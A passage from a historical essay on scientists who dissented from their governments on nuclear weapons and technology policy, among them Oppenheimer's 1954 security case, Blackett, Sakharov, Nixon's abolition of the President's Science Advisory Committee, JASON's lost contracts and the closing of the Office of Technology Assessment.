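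The historian of physics John Rigden thinks that Truman hardly listened to the scientists. In *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (2007), he writes that the President asked them no questions and heard only those eager to build. This fairly describes whom Truman met, but the committee's written advice did reach him with the Commission's memorandum, and Lilienthal, who agreed with most of it, was in the room. The advice of the committee's eight members therefore reached the President but did not change his mind.

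When the committee's members wrote their report, they were not yet opposing the government they advised. Truman had announced no policy on the Super, and three of the five commissioners they reported to came to share their view. Their access was not tested until 31 January. Truman's letter forbade officials to release anything further without his approval, and the members followed the rule that Primack and von Hippel later described. Conant and Oppenheimer considered resigning but stayed, and the committee argued its case inside the government.

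### Nine careers after the decision

Fifteen months after overruling the committee, Truman set up a Science Advisory Committee to advise him and his director of defence mobilization. Truman's *Letter to the Chairman, Science Advisory Committee* (1951) named eleven people, four of them because they held another office, such as the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences. Four of the other seven had signed the 1949 report: Conant, DuBridge, Oppenheimer and Buckley, whom Truman made chairman. The Physics History Network's *United States. Science Advisory Committee* shows that signatories chaired the new committee for its whole existence, first Buckley, then DuBridge, then Rabi.

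The table covers all nine members. Most of its dates for presidential committees come from that page and the Physics History Network's *United States. President’s Science Advisory Committee*, which is about the later White House committee. The dates for the board of the National Science Foundation, which funds civilian research, come from the National Science Board's *Former Board Members*.

| Member | Position in 1949 | Government posts after January 1950 | Access |
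|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | Majority | General Advisory Committee, as chairman, to 1952; Science Advisory Committee 1951–54; chairman of a State Department disarmament panel 1952–53; Commission consultant to 1954 | Lost in 1953–54 |
| Conant | Majority | General Advisory Committee to 1952; National Science Board 1950–53, first chairman; Science Advisory Committee 1951–53; High Commissioner, then ambassador, in West Germany 1953–57 | Kept |
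| DuBridge | Majority | General Advisory Committee to 1952; National Science Board 1950–54 and 1958–64; Science Advisory Committee 1951–56, chairman from 1952; President's science adviser 1969–70 | Kept |
| Buckley | Majority | General Advisory Committee until at least May 1954; Science Advisory Committee 1951–55, chairman to 1952 | Kept |
| Smith | Majority | General Advisory Committee to 1952; President's Science Advisory Committee 1959 | Returned after a gap |
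| Rowe | Majority | General Advisory Committee to 1950; on none of the other three bodies | Unclear |
| Rabi | Minority | General Advisory Committee to 1956, chairman from 1952; Science Advisory Committee 1952–57, chairman from 1956; President's Science Advisory Committee 1957–60 | Kept |
| Fermi | Minority | General Advisory Committee to 1950; consultant at Los Alamos; died in November 1954 | Kept until death |
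| Seaborg | Absent | General Advisory Committee to 1950; President's Science Advisory Committee 1959–61; chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission 1961–71 | Returned after a gap |

Six of the eight signatories, including Oppenheimer, received a new appointment to a presidential advisory committee after signing. Fermi spent part of the summer of 1950 at Los Alamos, working on the weapon he had called evil. Rowe, an executive of the United Fruit Company, may simply have gone back to business.

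Five of the eight were still on the General Advisory Committee when *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) described its work to physicists. Late that year Truman appointed successors to Conant, DuBridge and Oppenheimer at the same time, and Physics Today's *Miscellany* (1952) printed the names without giving a reason. All three were founding members whose six-year terms had run out. DuBridge became chairman of the Science Advisory Committee in the same year, and Rabi, who had signed the fiercer of the two annexes, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee. These facts count against the possibility that Truman replaced the three for their views, although supporters of the hydrogen bomb had lobbied against keeping Oppenheimer.

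These posts did not always bring influence. According to Rigden, Truman never sought the Science Advisory Committee's advice, and its members nearly resigned together before deciding to see whether Eisenhower would make better use of them. *The Chairman of the Science Advisory Committee (Buckley) to the President* warned Truman about complaints that Winston Churchill was going to raise over the exchange of defence research, but this was modest access, on a question far from the hydrogen bomb. The committee mattered more under Eisenhower, whom Rabi had befriended when Eisenhower was president of Columbia University. In October 1957, soon after the launch of Sputnik and eight years after opposing the hydrogen bomb, Rabi told Eisenhower that he needed a scientific adviser in the White House. Eisenhower appointed one within weeks.

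None of the eight signatories ever became a commissioner, and the offices with the power to decide went to other people. Truman made Dean chairman of the Commission in 1950, and Eisenhower appointed Strauss chairman in 1953. Both had been readier to build the bomb than the other commissioners. Truman kept Pike and Smyth on the Commission but promoted neither. Von Neumann, a mathematician who had favoured the hydrogen bomb, moved up from the General Advisory Committee to the Commission in October 1954, as Physics Today's *Atomic Energy Commission* (1954) reported. Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned hardest for it, went on advising governments for decades.

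Seaborg, who did not sign the statements against the Super, is the nearest thing to a comparison within the committee. Before the meeting he had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a great effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should refrain. He rose higher in the Commission than any of those who signed, but not until 1961. JTA's *Dr. Piore, Jewish Scientist, Named by Eisenhower to Advisory Body* shows that Eisenhower had brought him back to presidential advice only shortly before that, in the same period as Smith, who had signed.

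These appointments suggest that presidents selected more strictly for agreement when filling executive posts than advisory ones. There were very few appointments, however, and Dean also had the advantage of being the former law partner of Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee. The pattern would still make sense, because commissioners could vote against a policy that advisers could only argue against.

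### The case against Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer is the exception among the eight, and his is the case people cite for the strong form of the claim. In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the chief aide to McMahon's committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to keep secrets from Oppenheimer during the inquiry, and in December the Commission, now under Strauss, suspended his clearance.

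Kenneth Nichols, the Atomic Energy Commission's general manager, set out 24 charges against Oppenheimer. Twenty-three concerned his Communist and left-wing associations and what he had told the authorities about them. The most damaging dated from 1943, when his friend Haakon Chevalier mentioned a way of passing technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he was slow to report the approach and then gave security officers a false account of it. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, kept opposing it after Truman decided to pursue it, and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

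A three-man board heard J. Robert Oppenheimer's security case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. It found unanimously that he was loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority, Gordon Gray and Thomas Morgan, gave four reasons: a serious disregard for the security system, a susceptibility to influence, a lack of candour in his testimony, and disturbing conduct in the hydrogen-bomb programme. They objected that he had not shown enthusiasm for the programme once it was national policy, and said his enthusiasm would have drawn in other scientists, but they denied punishing him for an opinion. Ward Evans, the dissenter, answered that Oppenheimer had not hindered work on the hydrogen bomb and that the Atomic Energy Commission had known nearly all the damaging facts when it cleared him in 1947.

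On 29 June the Commission upheld the decision by four votes to one, a day before Oppenheimer's consultancy was due to expire. Strauss, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell based their opinion on defects in Oppenheimer's character and on his associations, and denied that his views on the hydrogen bomb had counted. Thomas Murray voted with them for different reasons. Smyth cast the only vote for Oppenheimer. Only two of the five had been commissioners in 1949, and both voted in 1954 in line with their earlier positions on the hydrogen bomb.

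The careers of the other signatories are the best evidence that the 1949 advice was not enough by itself to cost Oppenheimer his clearance. Eisenhower met the Science Advisory Committee sixteen days before the hearing opened, and *The President's Appointments* (1954) lists Buckley among those present. On 27 May, the date of the board's report against Oppenheimer, Rabi chaired the fortieth meeting of the General Advisory Committee and Buckley attended, according to the committee's minutes (1954). Conant, DuBridge, Fermi and Rabi all testified for Oppenheimer, and the Commission published the transcript. DuBridge and Rabi kept their chairmanships, and Conant stayed on as Eisenhower's representative in Germany.

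The Commission reviewed Oppenheimer's security file in 1947 and cleared him, with Strauss's vote, so his record alone was not enough to disqualify him then. By 1953, Senator Joseph McCarthy was at the height of his power, and a new executive order required that employing anyone in a government post be clearly consistent with national security, a harder standard to meet. Scientists with left-wing pasts who had played no part in the hydrogen-bomb debate were losing their work too, including Oppenheimer's brother Frank. A supporter of the bomb with Oppenheimer's file might also have been in trouble, though he would have had more influential allies.

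Oppenheimer's pursuers also had grievances beyond his advice on the Super. In 1949 he had mocked Strauss before a congressional committee over the export of radioactive isotopes, and Strauss did not forget it. He had annoyed the Air Force by supporting battlefield atomic weapons and air defence, which threatened the priority of its strategic bombers. During the case, Strauss received FBI reports of Oppenheimer's conversations with his own lawyers. Dissent could still have been a cause, because some of the enmity came from policy quarrels. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, told the board that the charges could be read as "placing a man on trial because he held opinions".

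Oppenheimer had also continued to dissent. In 1952 he and Bush led the State Department's disarmament panel in urging the government to postpone the first hydrogen-bomb test, which went ahead that November. His colleagues' careers again count against the simple explanation that he was charged because he dissented. Bush personally urged the secretary of state to accept the proposal and was never charged with anything, and Allen Dulles, another member of the panel, became director of the CIA in 1953.

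It is most likely that Oppenheimer's advice and the quarrels around it gave powerful officials a motive to act against him, and that his security file gave them the means. Had either been missing, they would probably have left him alone or eased him out less brutally. The government was selecting its advisers, but in a way that depended on a weakness most dissenters did not have.

Rabi testified that no trial was needed to stop taking Oppenheimer's advice: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period". Strauss could have quietly let the contract lapse. But every agency with secrets relied on the clearance, so revoking it also prevented Oppenheimer from advising the Army, the State Department or the Science Advisory Committee on anything classified, whatever they thought of him. President Johnson gave him the Commission's Enrico Fermi Award in 1963, but he died in 1967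 without his clearance. The Department of Energy, the Commission's successor, vacated the 1954 decision in 2022 on the ground that the process had been unfair.

### Blackett in Britain

The physicist Patrick Blackett lost his access to government while he was still arguing his case in private. He had advised the armed services with distinction during the war, and in August 1945 Clement Attlee's new Labour government put him on its Advisory Committee on Atomic Energy. That November he wrote a paper arguing that Britain should not make atomic bombs because they would probably reduce its security. The chiefs of staff rejected it, and Attlee noted that Blackett was a distinguished scientist but a layman on the political and military problems he was discussing.

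In January 1947 a few ministers secretly decided to build the bomb without consulting the committee. Blackett made his case again that year but had no further part in nuclear policy. In 1948 he took his argument to the public in a book, *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*, and a few weeks later he won the Nobel Prize for physics. The book made his return less likely, but his exclusion had begun before it was published. Attlee's ministers had bypassed the whole committee, including the members who agreed with them, so his exclusion was partly due to secrecy. He also seems to have been excluded because he disagreed with them.

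Blackett still held some government posts. From 1949 he sat on the board of the National Research Development Corporation, a public body for turning inventions into products, which Harold Wilson had set up as Attlee's trade minister. When Wilson became prime minister in 1964, Blackett became scientific adviser to the new Ministry of Technology and deputy chairman of its advisory council. He returned because Wilson valued him and the subject had changed, not because of which party was in power, since Labour had also excluded him. He advised Wilson's government on computers and industry, while it kept Britain's nuclear weapons.

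### Sakharov in the Soviet Union

Andrei Sakharov kept his access longer than one might expect of a dissenter under a dictatorship. He joined the Soviet thermonuclear project in 1948 and became one of its chief designers. At a banquet after the successful test of November 1955, he proposed a toast to bombs that would explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Nedelin, who had commanded the test, replied with a coarse joke implying that the scientists should make the weapons and leave the aiming to others. Sakharov later said this was when he understood his position.

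From 1957 Sakharov worried about fallout. He calculated how many people radioactive carbon from atmospheric tests would eventually kill, and in 1958 he tried to have a series of tests postponed. At a Kremlin meeting in July 1961 he passed Nikita Khrushchev a note arguing against a resumption of testing. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the guests at lunch, telling them that Sakharov was a good scientist who should leave foreign policy to the specialists. The tests resumed, and that October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons that Sakharov had helped to design. A few months later he received his third medal as a Hero of Socialist Labour. In 1962 he failed to stop a test that he thought pointless. He also suggested to the minister in charge of the programme that Moscow propose a treaty banning all tests except those underground. The superpowers signed such a treaty in 1963.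 Sakharov believed that his suggestion had helped, though the idea was old and others were also pushing it.

For about ten years Andrei Sakharov raised objections, was usually overruled, and went back to designing weapons. The Soviet government tolerated this largely because it needed him and because he objected only to people cleared to hear it. In 1967 he wrote to the Party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, on behalf of arrested dissidents, and lost his post as head of a department, though he stayed at the laboratory. In 1968 he let an essay, *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence and Intellectual Freedom*, circulate in typescript. Newspapers in the Netherlands and the United States published it in July, and within weeks the authorities barred him from secret work.

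This comparison within Sakharov's career is the best evidence in the group that going public matters more than disagreeing, but other things also changed. The essay differed from his earlier objections in content as well as audience, since it attacked censorship and the Soviet political system in addition to the arms race. Khrushchev, who tolerated the earlier objections, had fallen in 1964, and by 1968 the laboratory needed Sakharov less than it had in the 1950s. He never returned to weapons work. The authorities exiled him to Gorky in 1980, and Mikhail Gorbachev let him come back in December 1986. He spent his last months in 1989 as an elected deputy, arguing with Gorbachev on television.

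### What separates those who lost access

Three of the ten dissenters, Oppenheimer, Blackett and Sakharov, lost their access to nuclear policy or secret work. Conant, DuBridge, Rabi and Buckley kept theirs for years and took on new posts. Smith left and came back. Fermi kept his until he died, and Rowe is impossible to classify. Blackett later regained a place in government and Sakharov regained a hearing, but neither returned to the work he had been excluded from.

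Neither disagreement with the patron's decision nor the strength of the objection can explain the difference between these groups. All ten disagreed. *Containing science*, a thesis on American scientists who challenged nuclear weapons, argues that the government questioned the loyalty of some who made moral arguments and put up rival experts against those who made technical ones. But Fermi and Rabi made the most openly moral argument among the eight, and nobody put them on trial. Being right did not help much either. Herbert York, who ran the weapons laboratory founded at Livermore in 1952 and later sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically correct, but his book came two decades after Oppenheimer lost his clearance.

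Whether advisers dissented in private or in public explains somewhat better who lost access. Keeping dissent private seems to have protected most of them, but not all. All eight Americans objected in private, and only one of them lost access as a punishment. Sakharov lost his when he published. But Blackett's exclusion began before he published anything, and the charges against Oppenheimer were mainly about private conduct, although he had published a cautious article in 1953 asking for more openness about nuclear weapons.

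A change of patron accounts for the timing in several cases. Oppenheimer was safe while Dean ran the Commission and was suspended within six months of Strauss taking over. Rabi's influence grew when his friend Eisenhower became President, and Blackett's when Wilson became prime minister. But this explanation fits too easily. Eisenhower's arrival was bad for Oppenheimer and good for Rabi, so the explanation covers both cases only if the relevant patron was Strauss for Oppenheimer and Eisenhower for Rabi. It would be more useful if someone could identify beforehand which official's opinion would matter.

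The claim about access may still hold if it is limited to scientists who rejected the government's broader aims. The eight opposed one weapon, but their report also asked for more fissile material and more battlefield bombs, and they shared Truman's aim of staying stronger than the Soviet Union. Hymans describes this pattern on a larger scale in his review of *Scientists at War* (2016), the historian Sarah Bridger's book about scientists and Cold War weapons. In his summary, governments accepted course corrections from scientists who broadly supported the confrontation with communism, and listened less as the scientists came to reject it. Under Eisenhower and Kennedy, advisers who wanted to restrain the arms race, Rabi among them, helped bring about the test ban from the inside.

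If only disagreement about such basic aims counts, the careers of the eight are consistent with the strong form of the claim. But the claim then allows a great deal of dissent, because an adviser could oppose the most destructive weapon yet proposed and still count as agreeing with the patron. Hymans also notes that cause ran in both directions, since scientists whom the government ignored became more hostile to it. Bridger gives a different explanation, that the elite scientists lost their monopoly on the relevant skills as defence research spread to new firms and universities. This would mean that they were indispensable at first but not later.

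Rabi, DuBridge, Conant and Buckley refute the strong form of the claim if it means that anyone who opposes a major decision will soon be out, but not if it covers only advisers who *keep* opposing the government. Most of the eight accepted the decision after January 1950, and Oppenheimer stopped resisting the design when a better idea for it appeared in 1951. A membership list doesn't show how much of this was a change of mind and how much was adaptation.

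Eight people are also too few to show how likely dissenters were to lose access as a punishment. If each had faced an even chance of losing it, one loss or none would occur only about 4 per cent of the time, so a risk that high is unlikely. With a one-in-four chance for each, the same result would occur about 37 per cent of the time, and a one-in-four risk of losing one's career is enough to keep people quiet. The calculation treats the eight as independent cases, but they had signed together. To punish them all, the government would have had to do without two Nobel laureates, the presidents of Harvard and Caltech and the head of Bell Laboratories. Blackett, by contrast, was alone on his committee in opposing a British bomb, and Sakharov had few open allies.

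Relying on famous scientists distorts the evidence in both directions. Blackett and Sakharov are well known partly because of what happened to them, so adding them to the American group raises the apparent rate of loss. The eight Americans had reputations, salaries and friends that did not depend on the Commission, so they risked less by dissenting than a thirty-year-old physicist at Los Alamos with a mortgage and a clearance. These lists omit any such physicist who objected to the Super in 1950 and whose contract was not renewed the following year.

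## What happened to advisory bodies that contradicted their sponsors

Strauss needed a security file, a hearing and a vote to shut Oppenheimer out of secret work. A committee is easier to get rid of, because its sponsor can stop paying for it or leave its seats empty. The President's Science Advisory Committee, the defence advisers known as JASON, and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment each told powerful people that a project they favoured would not work. The committee and the office no longer exist, while JASON has lost its contract twice and found a new one each time.

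| Body | Unwelcome advice | Did it become public? | What the patron did | Who else could end or save it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957–73 | Missile defence would fail, and the government should stop funding a supersonic airliner | Yes, when members and former members testified to Congress | Nixon abolished it | Nobody outside the White House |
| JASON, since 1960 | Bombing North Vietnam was not cutting off supplies, among much else | Seldom at the time | Pentagon offices dropped it in 2002 and 2019 | Other agencies with their own budgets |
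| Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–95 | A near-perfect missile defence in space was a very remote prospect | Yes, in a published paper | Congress stopped its funding eleven years later | Nobody outside Congress |

### Missile defence, the supersonic airliner and Nixon

The President's Science Advisory Committee consisted of outside scientists who served part-time under the President's full-time science adviser. For ten years its private advice helped keep the United States from deploying a missile defence. Its members argued that an attacker could defeat the interceptors by adding warheads and decoys, and Eisenhower and Kennedy both decided against deployment after consulting them. In 1967 President Johnson heard the same argument from every past and present science adviser but approved a limited system anyway.

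Some of the scientists now took their case to the public. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, had designed the device for the first full hydrogen-bomb test in 1952, which made him hard to dismiss as an enemy of weapons. In March 1968 he and the physicist Hans Bethe published an article against missile defence in *Scientific American*. Garwin's list of his advisory work, *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, describes the article as a public summary of what they had done on the committee's panels.

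Nixon announced his version of the system, Safeguard, in March 1969, and the Pentagon consulted the committee three days later. Officials still wanted to use its members' names. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, told senators that he had discussed Safeguard with Wolfgang Panofsky, who had chaired the committee's panel on strategic weapons. Panofsky told them that they had met by chance at an airport and talked for half an hour, and that he thought Safeguard unwise. The next year the Pentagon's research director claimed the support of an expert panel, and two of its members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to the Senate to deny it. In *The Advisor's Dilemma*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel found that advisers directly contradicted officials only when officials had misquoted them by name. The administration had therefore provoked some of the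 public dissent that angered Nixon.

The other quarrel was over a supersonic airliner that Kennedy had committed the government in 1963 to helping industry build. He wanted it to weigh 350,000 pounds and produce a tolerable sonic boom. By 1969 the design weighed 750,000 pounds, and its boom had increased too. Nixon ordered two reviews, one by senior officials and one by outside experts under Garwin. *The Supersonic Transport*, another chapter by Primack and von Hippel, recounts that the officials' panels gave highly unfavourable assessments and that Garwin's group recommended that the government end the contracts and withdraw its support. Nixon went ahead with the project that September and kept Garwin's report secret.

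Garwin testified against the aircraft at the invitation of several congressional committees, after DuBridge, by then Nixon's science adviser, mentioned his report in public. Garwin told them that whenever Boeing missed a specification, the aviation agency issued an easier one. He also said that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The aircraft's noise rating was 125 decibels, 17 above the limit for ordinary jets. Every 10 decibels is a tenfold increase in sound power, so 17 decibels is an increase of 10^1.7, or about 50 times. In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 against more money, and in 1971 both houses ended the project.

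It is harder to say how much of this was Garwin's doing. Primack and von Hippel thought the most effective scientist in the campaign was perhaps William Shurcliff, a physicist who ran a citizens' league in his spare time and used only public information. By 1970 the environment had also become an election issue and the budget was tight. Garwin's years inside the government did help him get a hearing. His case resembles the earlier example of the ministry and the legislative committee, where one patron ignores a critic who is useful to another that already has doubts.

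Nixon did not clearly punish either of two other critics. DuBridge had written in March 1969 that the government should not subsidise the aircraft. A year later he told Congress that he now shared the President's faith in it, and he told one congressman, "I am a soldier". He left office within months, though he was nearly 69 and may have been ready to go. Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, testified in May 1970 that a fleet of the aircraft might damage the ozone layer and alter the climate. Primack and von Hippel call him the only important administration official whose public testimony harmed the project. In 1973 Nixon promoted him to run the Environmental Protection Agency.

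### Why Nixon abolished the committee

The committee learned in the autumn of 1972 that Nixon had dismissed it, at a meeting called to discuss how to improve its relations with him. In *Tumult*, a chapter of his memoirs, Stever (2002) recalls arriving late and meeting the physicist Luis Alvarez, who was leaving. "We've been fired," Alvarez said. Stever was director of the National Science Foundation at the time, and in January 1973 he learned that it would take over much of the work of the Office of Science and Technology, which Nixon was also abolishing. Nixon could dismiss the committee without asking Congress. Congress had 60 days to object to the plan that abolished the office, but it did not. One congressman told Stever that he supposed a president could organise his White House as he liked.

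Issues in Science and Technology's *Science, Politics, and U.S. Democracy* presents the committee's abolition as punishment. By its account, the science adviser had passed on Nixon's assurance that members could testify on either side without resigning. One member then testified against missile defence, making clear that he spoke only for himself and used no inside information. The press still treated his testimony as a sign of what the committee had told Nixon, and Nixon reacted by abolishing the committee.

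There is good evidence that Nixon wanted to punish scientists for dissent. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser and now president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opposed Safeguard, and Nixon ordered his staff to cut off MIT's federal funding. The order went to Edward David, DuBridge's successor and once Wiesner's doctoral student. David told Pielke and Klein (2009), in *The Rise and Fall of the Science Advisor to the President*, that he went back to his office and did nothing. Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman then called and advised him to keep doing nothing until the matter went away, which it did.

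The timing is hard to explain as punishment, however, because the offending testimony came in 1969 and 1970 and Nixon waited until after his re-election in 1972 to act. The plan that abolished the Office of Science and Technology also abolished the National Aeronautics and Space Council and the Office of Emergency Preparedness, neither of which had led any opposition to him. Stever thinks it simplistic to blame the quarrel over missile defence alone. Under Eisenhower, he writes, the science adviser and the committee were almost the only people in the White House working on national security. Kennedy then enlarged the staff of the National Security Council, and the scientists took on subjects such as food and pollution, where their advice was less decisive and several other offices also claimed a role. Johnson's political staff had already begun to lose confidence in the scientists during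 the Vietnam War.

The science adviser's growing role in budget work is a weaker explanation, because most of that growth came later. Pielke and Klein found that Johnson's adviser never mentioned the federal budget in his lecture or interview. In 1973 David proposed a formal share in preparing it, but the budget office had little interest. The role became official only when Congress re-created the adviser's office under President Ford, and Carter extended it in 1978. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is another possible cause, but it can hardly have created an animosity that was already several years old. The act required most advisory committees to open their meetings and announce their agendas in advance. Brooks, a former member of the committee, thought the agenda requirement was a particular problem for high-level advice.

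Reorganisation explains fairly well why the office ended, since Nixon moved its duties elsewhere, but not why the committee did, since it cost little and he could have attached it to the National Science Foundation. When Stever told Nixon's aides that the government still needed something like the committee, they said that would not happen, and he recalls that people in the White House could not bear to hear its name. The most likely explanation is that the committee had stopped being indispensable by the late 1960s, and that its members' dissent in public testimony, which might have earned it only a scolding in 1958, then gave Nixon a reason to get rid of it.

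While Nixon was overruling the scientists on missile defence and the airliner, DuBridge had some important success with him in private. The United States had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but had not ratified it. Bridger's *Scientists at War* credits patient prodding by DuBridge and other scientists with winning the administration's support for ratification and with curbing the use of defoliants in Southeast Asia. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* recorded Nixon's decisions on these weapons in November 1969, including the decision to send the Protocol to the Senate.

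DuBridge's success had limits. Kissinger later told Ford, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, that Nixon had asked for ratification on the understanding that the treaty allowed the first use of tear gas and herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam. The Senate committee would not accept that understanding, and the United States did not ratify until 1975. Nixon also went further than DuBridge advised on toxins. In February 1970 DuBridge recommended, in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser*, that the Pentagon remain free to develop toxins that it could synthesise as ordinary chemicals, but Nixon renounced toxins made by any method that same month. Nixon may already have been moving in this direction, so some of DuBridge's apparent influence may have been shared belief.

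### JASON's two rescues

JASON is a group of several dozen scientists, mostly university professors, who spend part of each summer studying problems for the Pentagon and other agencies. Its members choose their own successors. Most of the work is secret, and the group does not campaign for its conclusions.

In the summer of 1966 some members of Jason, a group of scientists who advised the Defense Department, studied the bombing of North Vietnam. They concluded that it was not working, and made no moral argument against it. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, attached their conclusions to a memorandum urging President Johnson not to increase the bombing, but Johnson was not persuaded. The government adopted part of the group's alternative, a barrier of electronic sensors to detect men and supplies moving south, and continued the bombing alongside it. A second study in December 1967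 again found the bombing ineffective. One leader of the 1966 study told Primack and von Hippel that he had been "a dupe" and had resigned from all his advisory posts because of the episode.

The Pentagon kept JASON on through all this. JASON's first serious break with a patron came in 2002, over membership. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds risky military research and held JASON's main contract, wanted the group to admit three people the agency had chosen. JASON refused, saying that its members picked one another for scientific merit. The agency, which complained that a group full of physicists had not kept up with its newer interests, withdrew its support. JASON also lost access to its other customers' money, which passed through the same contract. Within months a more senior Pentagon research office had taken over as sponsor.

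The agency openly tried to select its advisers and failed. But it may have wanted different expertise more than different opinions, and the dispute doesn't show what the three candidates would have advised.

The second break came in March 2019, when Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, ended JASON's contract. The department said it needed only one study, so a contract for several was no longer economical. Some outsiders suspected that JASON's independence had annoyed someone, but a link to any particular report is unconfirmed. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's warheads, then gave JASON a short contract because Congress had asked the agency for a JASON study of how plutonium ages in warheads. Later that year, Congress told the Pentagon to engage JASON again, through a different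 under secretary.

The agency that rescued JASON in 2019 had previously received unwelcome advice from it. In 2009 the group found that existing warheads could last for decades more with the kind of refurbishment already under way, which weakened the case for the new designs that some officials and laboratory directors wanted. JASON was still useful to them, and its record of disagreeing may even have made its approval more persuasive in Congress, as one would expect from the formal models.

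### Ashton Carter and the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, partly so that it would no longer depend on the executive branch for technical advice. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. The office became more important in March 1983, when President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to defend the country against nuclear missiles, partly from space. The President's Science Advisory Committee no longer existed to examine the idea. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, told Pielke and Klein that he was "a single-issue Science Advisor", and the issue was missile defence. Garfield complained in *Democratizing Science Advice* that Reagan's science advisers served as advocates of his policies.

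In April 1984 the office published a paper on space-based weapons by Ashton Carter, a 29-year-old physicist who had recently worked in the Pentagon. Carter had access to secret material and examined the lasers and particle beams that might destroy missiles in the first few minutes of flight, while their engines were burning. Satellites in low orbit spend most of their time over the wrong part of the Earth, so a defender needs many in space for each one in range. The attacker can force the defender to add more by building missiles that burn out sooner, or by building more missiles. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation" or policy.

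The Pentagon's missile-defence office asked for the paper's withdrawal, and scientists at Los Alamos disputed its calculations. The Office of Technology Assessment had outside reviewers examine the paper and stood by it. It then gave Congress two longer assessments, in 1985 and 1988, which were also sceptical. The attacks came from the executive branch, but Congress funded the office. Democrats controlled the House, where many members doubted Reagan's plan and welcomed arguments against it.

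That protection ended when the Republicans won both houses in November 1994. Their leaders had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and the office was the smallest of Congress's four research agencies, with about 200 staff and a budget of about $22 million. Critics said that its studies were slow and that other agencies could do the work. Some conservatives also still resented its reports on missile defence. Amo Houghton, a Republican member of its board, fought to save it, and the House at one point voted to keep it, but the final budget gave it only enough money to close down in September 1995.

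Most of the members who voted in 1995 probably had concerns other than avenging an eleven-year-old dispute. Carter's paper probably made the office a few lasting enemies, who got their chance when a new majority needed something to cut. The office also lacked committed supporters. Its reports usually set out options without recommending one, which kept it acceptable to both parties but gave few members a strong reason to defend it.

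Carter became an assistant secretary of defence under President Clinton in 1993, two years before the office closed. Under President Obama he ran weapons buying, then became deputy secretary, and he was Secretary of Defense from 2015 to 2017. He had doubted that a particular defence would work, but he had never disputed that the country should be strongly armed, and in 2006 he publicly urged the Bush administration to destroy a North Korean missile on its launch pad. His career is a good counterexample to the idea that criticising a president's favourite weapon ruins an expert. It is much weaker evidence about experts who reject the Pentagon's aims, and he held all his high offices under Democrats, who had been less fond of the weapon.

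### The adviser's dilemma

Primack and von Hippel called the choice that Garwin and the JASON members faced "the advisor's dilemma." An adviser discovers that officials are misleading the public about the technical basis of a decision. If he speaks out, he will probably lose his access, and a "yes man" may take his place. If he keeps quiet, he can still argue within the government. But his silence leaves Congress and the public ill-informed and less able to hold the officials to account, so the officials have less reason to heed anyone's objections, including his. Thomson's "effectiveness" trap describes the same habit of keeping quiet to preserve influence, as an insider sees it. Primack and von Hippel add that the habit weakens everyone else's ability to check the government.

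Primack and von Hippel also thought that advisers are bad at weighing staying against speaking out. People know how hard today's battle is but imagine that future ones will be easier, and the two suggested that such hopes often have to be cut by a factor of ten. Suppose, with invented figures, that an adviser expects a 20 per cent chance of changing each of the next ten decisions if he stays, and a 50 per cent chance of changing the present one if he speaks out. Staying appears to be worth two changed decisions, and speaking out half of one. If his real chance inside is 2 per cent, staying is worth only a fifth of a decision, and he should speak out.

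The insider could fairly reply that the 50 per cent may reflect the same optimism. Primack and von Hippel themselves warned that a single public statement usually only antagonises officials, and that an adviser who wants to win has to campaign for as long as it takes. Their best example is the supersonic airliner, which Congress cancelled for several reasons. The public campaign against Safeguard was at least as distinguished, but the Senate still approved construction in 1969, on the Vice President's casting vote.

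Confidentiality has also produced results that a public fight might not have. Insiders argue, as Mervis reports in *Mr. President, What About...?*, that advice to a president must stay confidential to be useful, even though the advisers' authority depends on public trust. DuBridge's work on the Geneva Protocol supports this, as does David's private memorandum to Nixon, which helped to save the last two Apollo moon landings when political aides feared an accident before the 1972 election. Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, refused to endorse a target of 20 per cent renewable energy by 2000 because he thought it unachievable. Carter adopted the target anyway and kept Press as his adviser.

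The history of missile defence suggests that the choice between advising privately and speaking publicly depends on timing. Private advice worked as long as presidents were willing to be persuaded, and ten years without a deployment was a good result for advisers who stayed silent in public. By September 1967 Johnson had heard the scientists' best case and rejected it, so Bethe and Garwin gave up much less by publishing than they would have in 1960. Johnson had by then been equally clear in refusing the advice of the JASON members who had studied the bombing of Vietnam, but they stayed silent. The public learned of their findings from the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the war that Daniel Ellsberg leaked in 1971. Their silence had no obvious benefit on Vietnam, though it may have helped JASON to survive.

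### Individuals, institutions and separate budgets

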